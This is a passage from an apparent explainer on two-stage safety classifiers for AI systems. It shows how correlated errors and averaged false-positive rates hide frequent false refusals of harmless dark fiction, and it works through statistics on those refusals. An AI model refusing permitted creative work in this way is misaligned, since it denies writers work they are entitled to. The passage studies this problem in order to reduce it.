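This calculation assumes that the second check doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If training has made both too likely to flag stories, the larger model will confirm many of the false alarms about fiction. A developer should therefore measure how often the second check clears harmless stories in particular.

An average false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 false alarms in about a million exchanges, an average rate of 0.1%. If dark fiction makes up 2% of the traffic but half of the false alarms, its rate is 500 in about 20,000, or 2.5%. If these errors were independent, someone who sent 40 messages while writing a dark story would have about a 64% chance of at least one false refusal, compared with about 4% at the average rate.

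When an answer is too dangerous to release before a second check finishes, the system can hold it until then. A harmless user has to wait but still gets the story.
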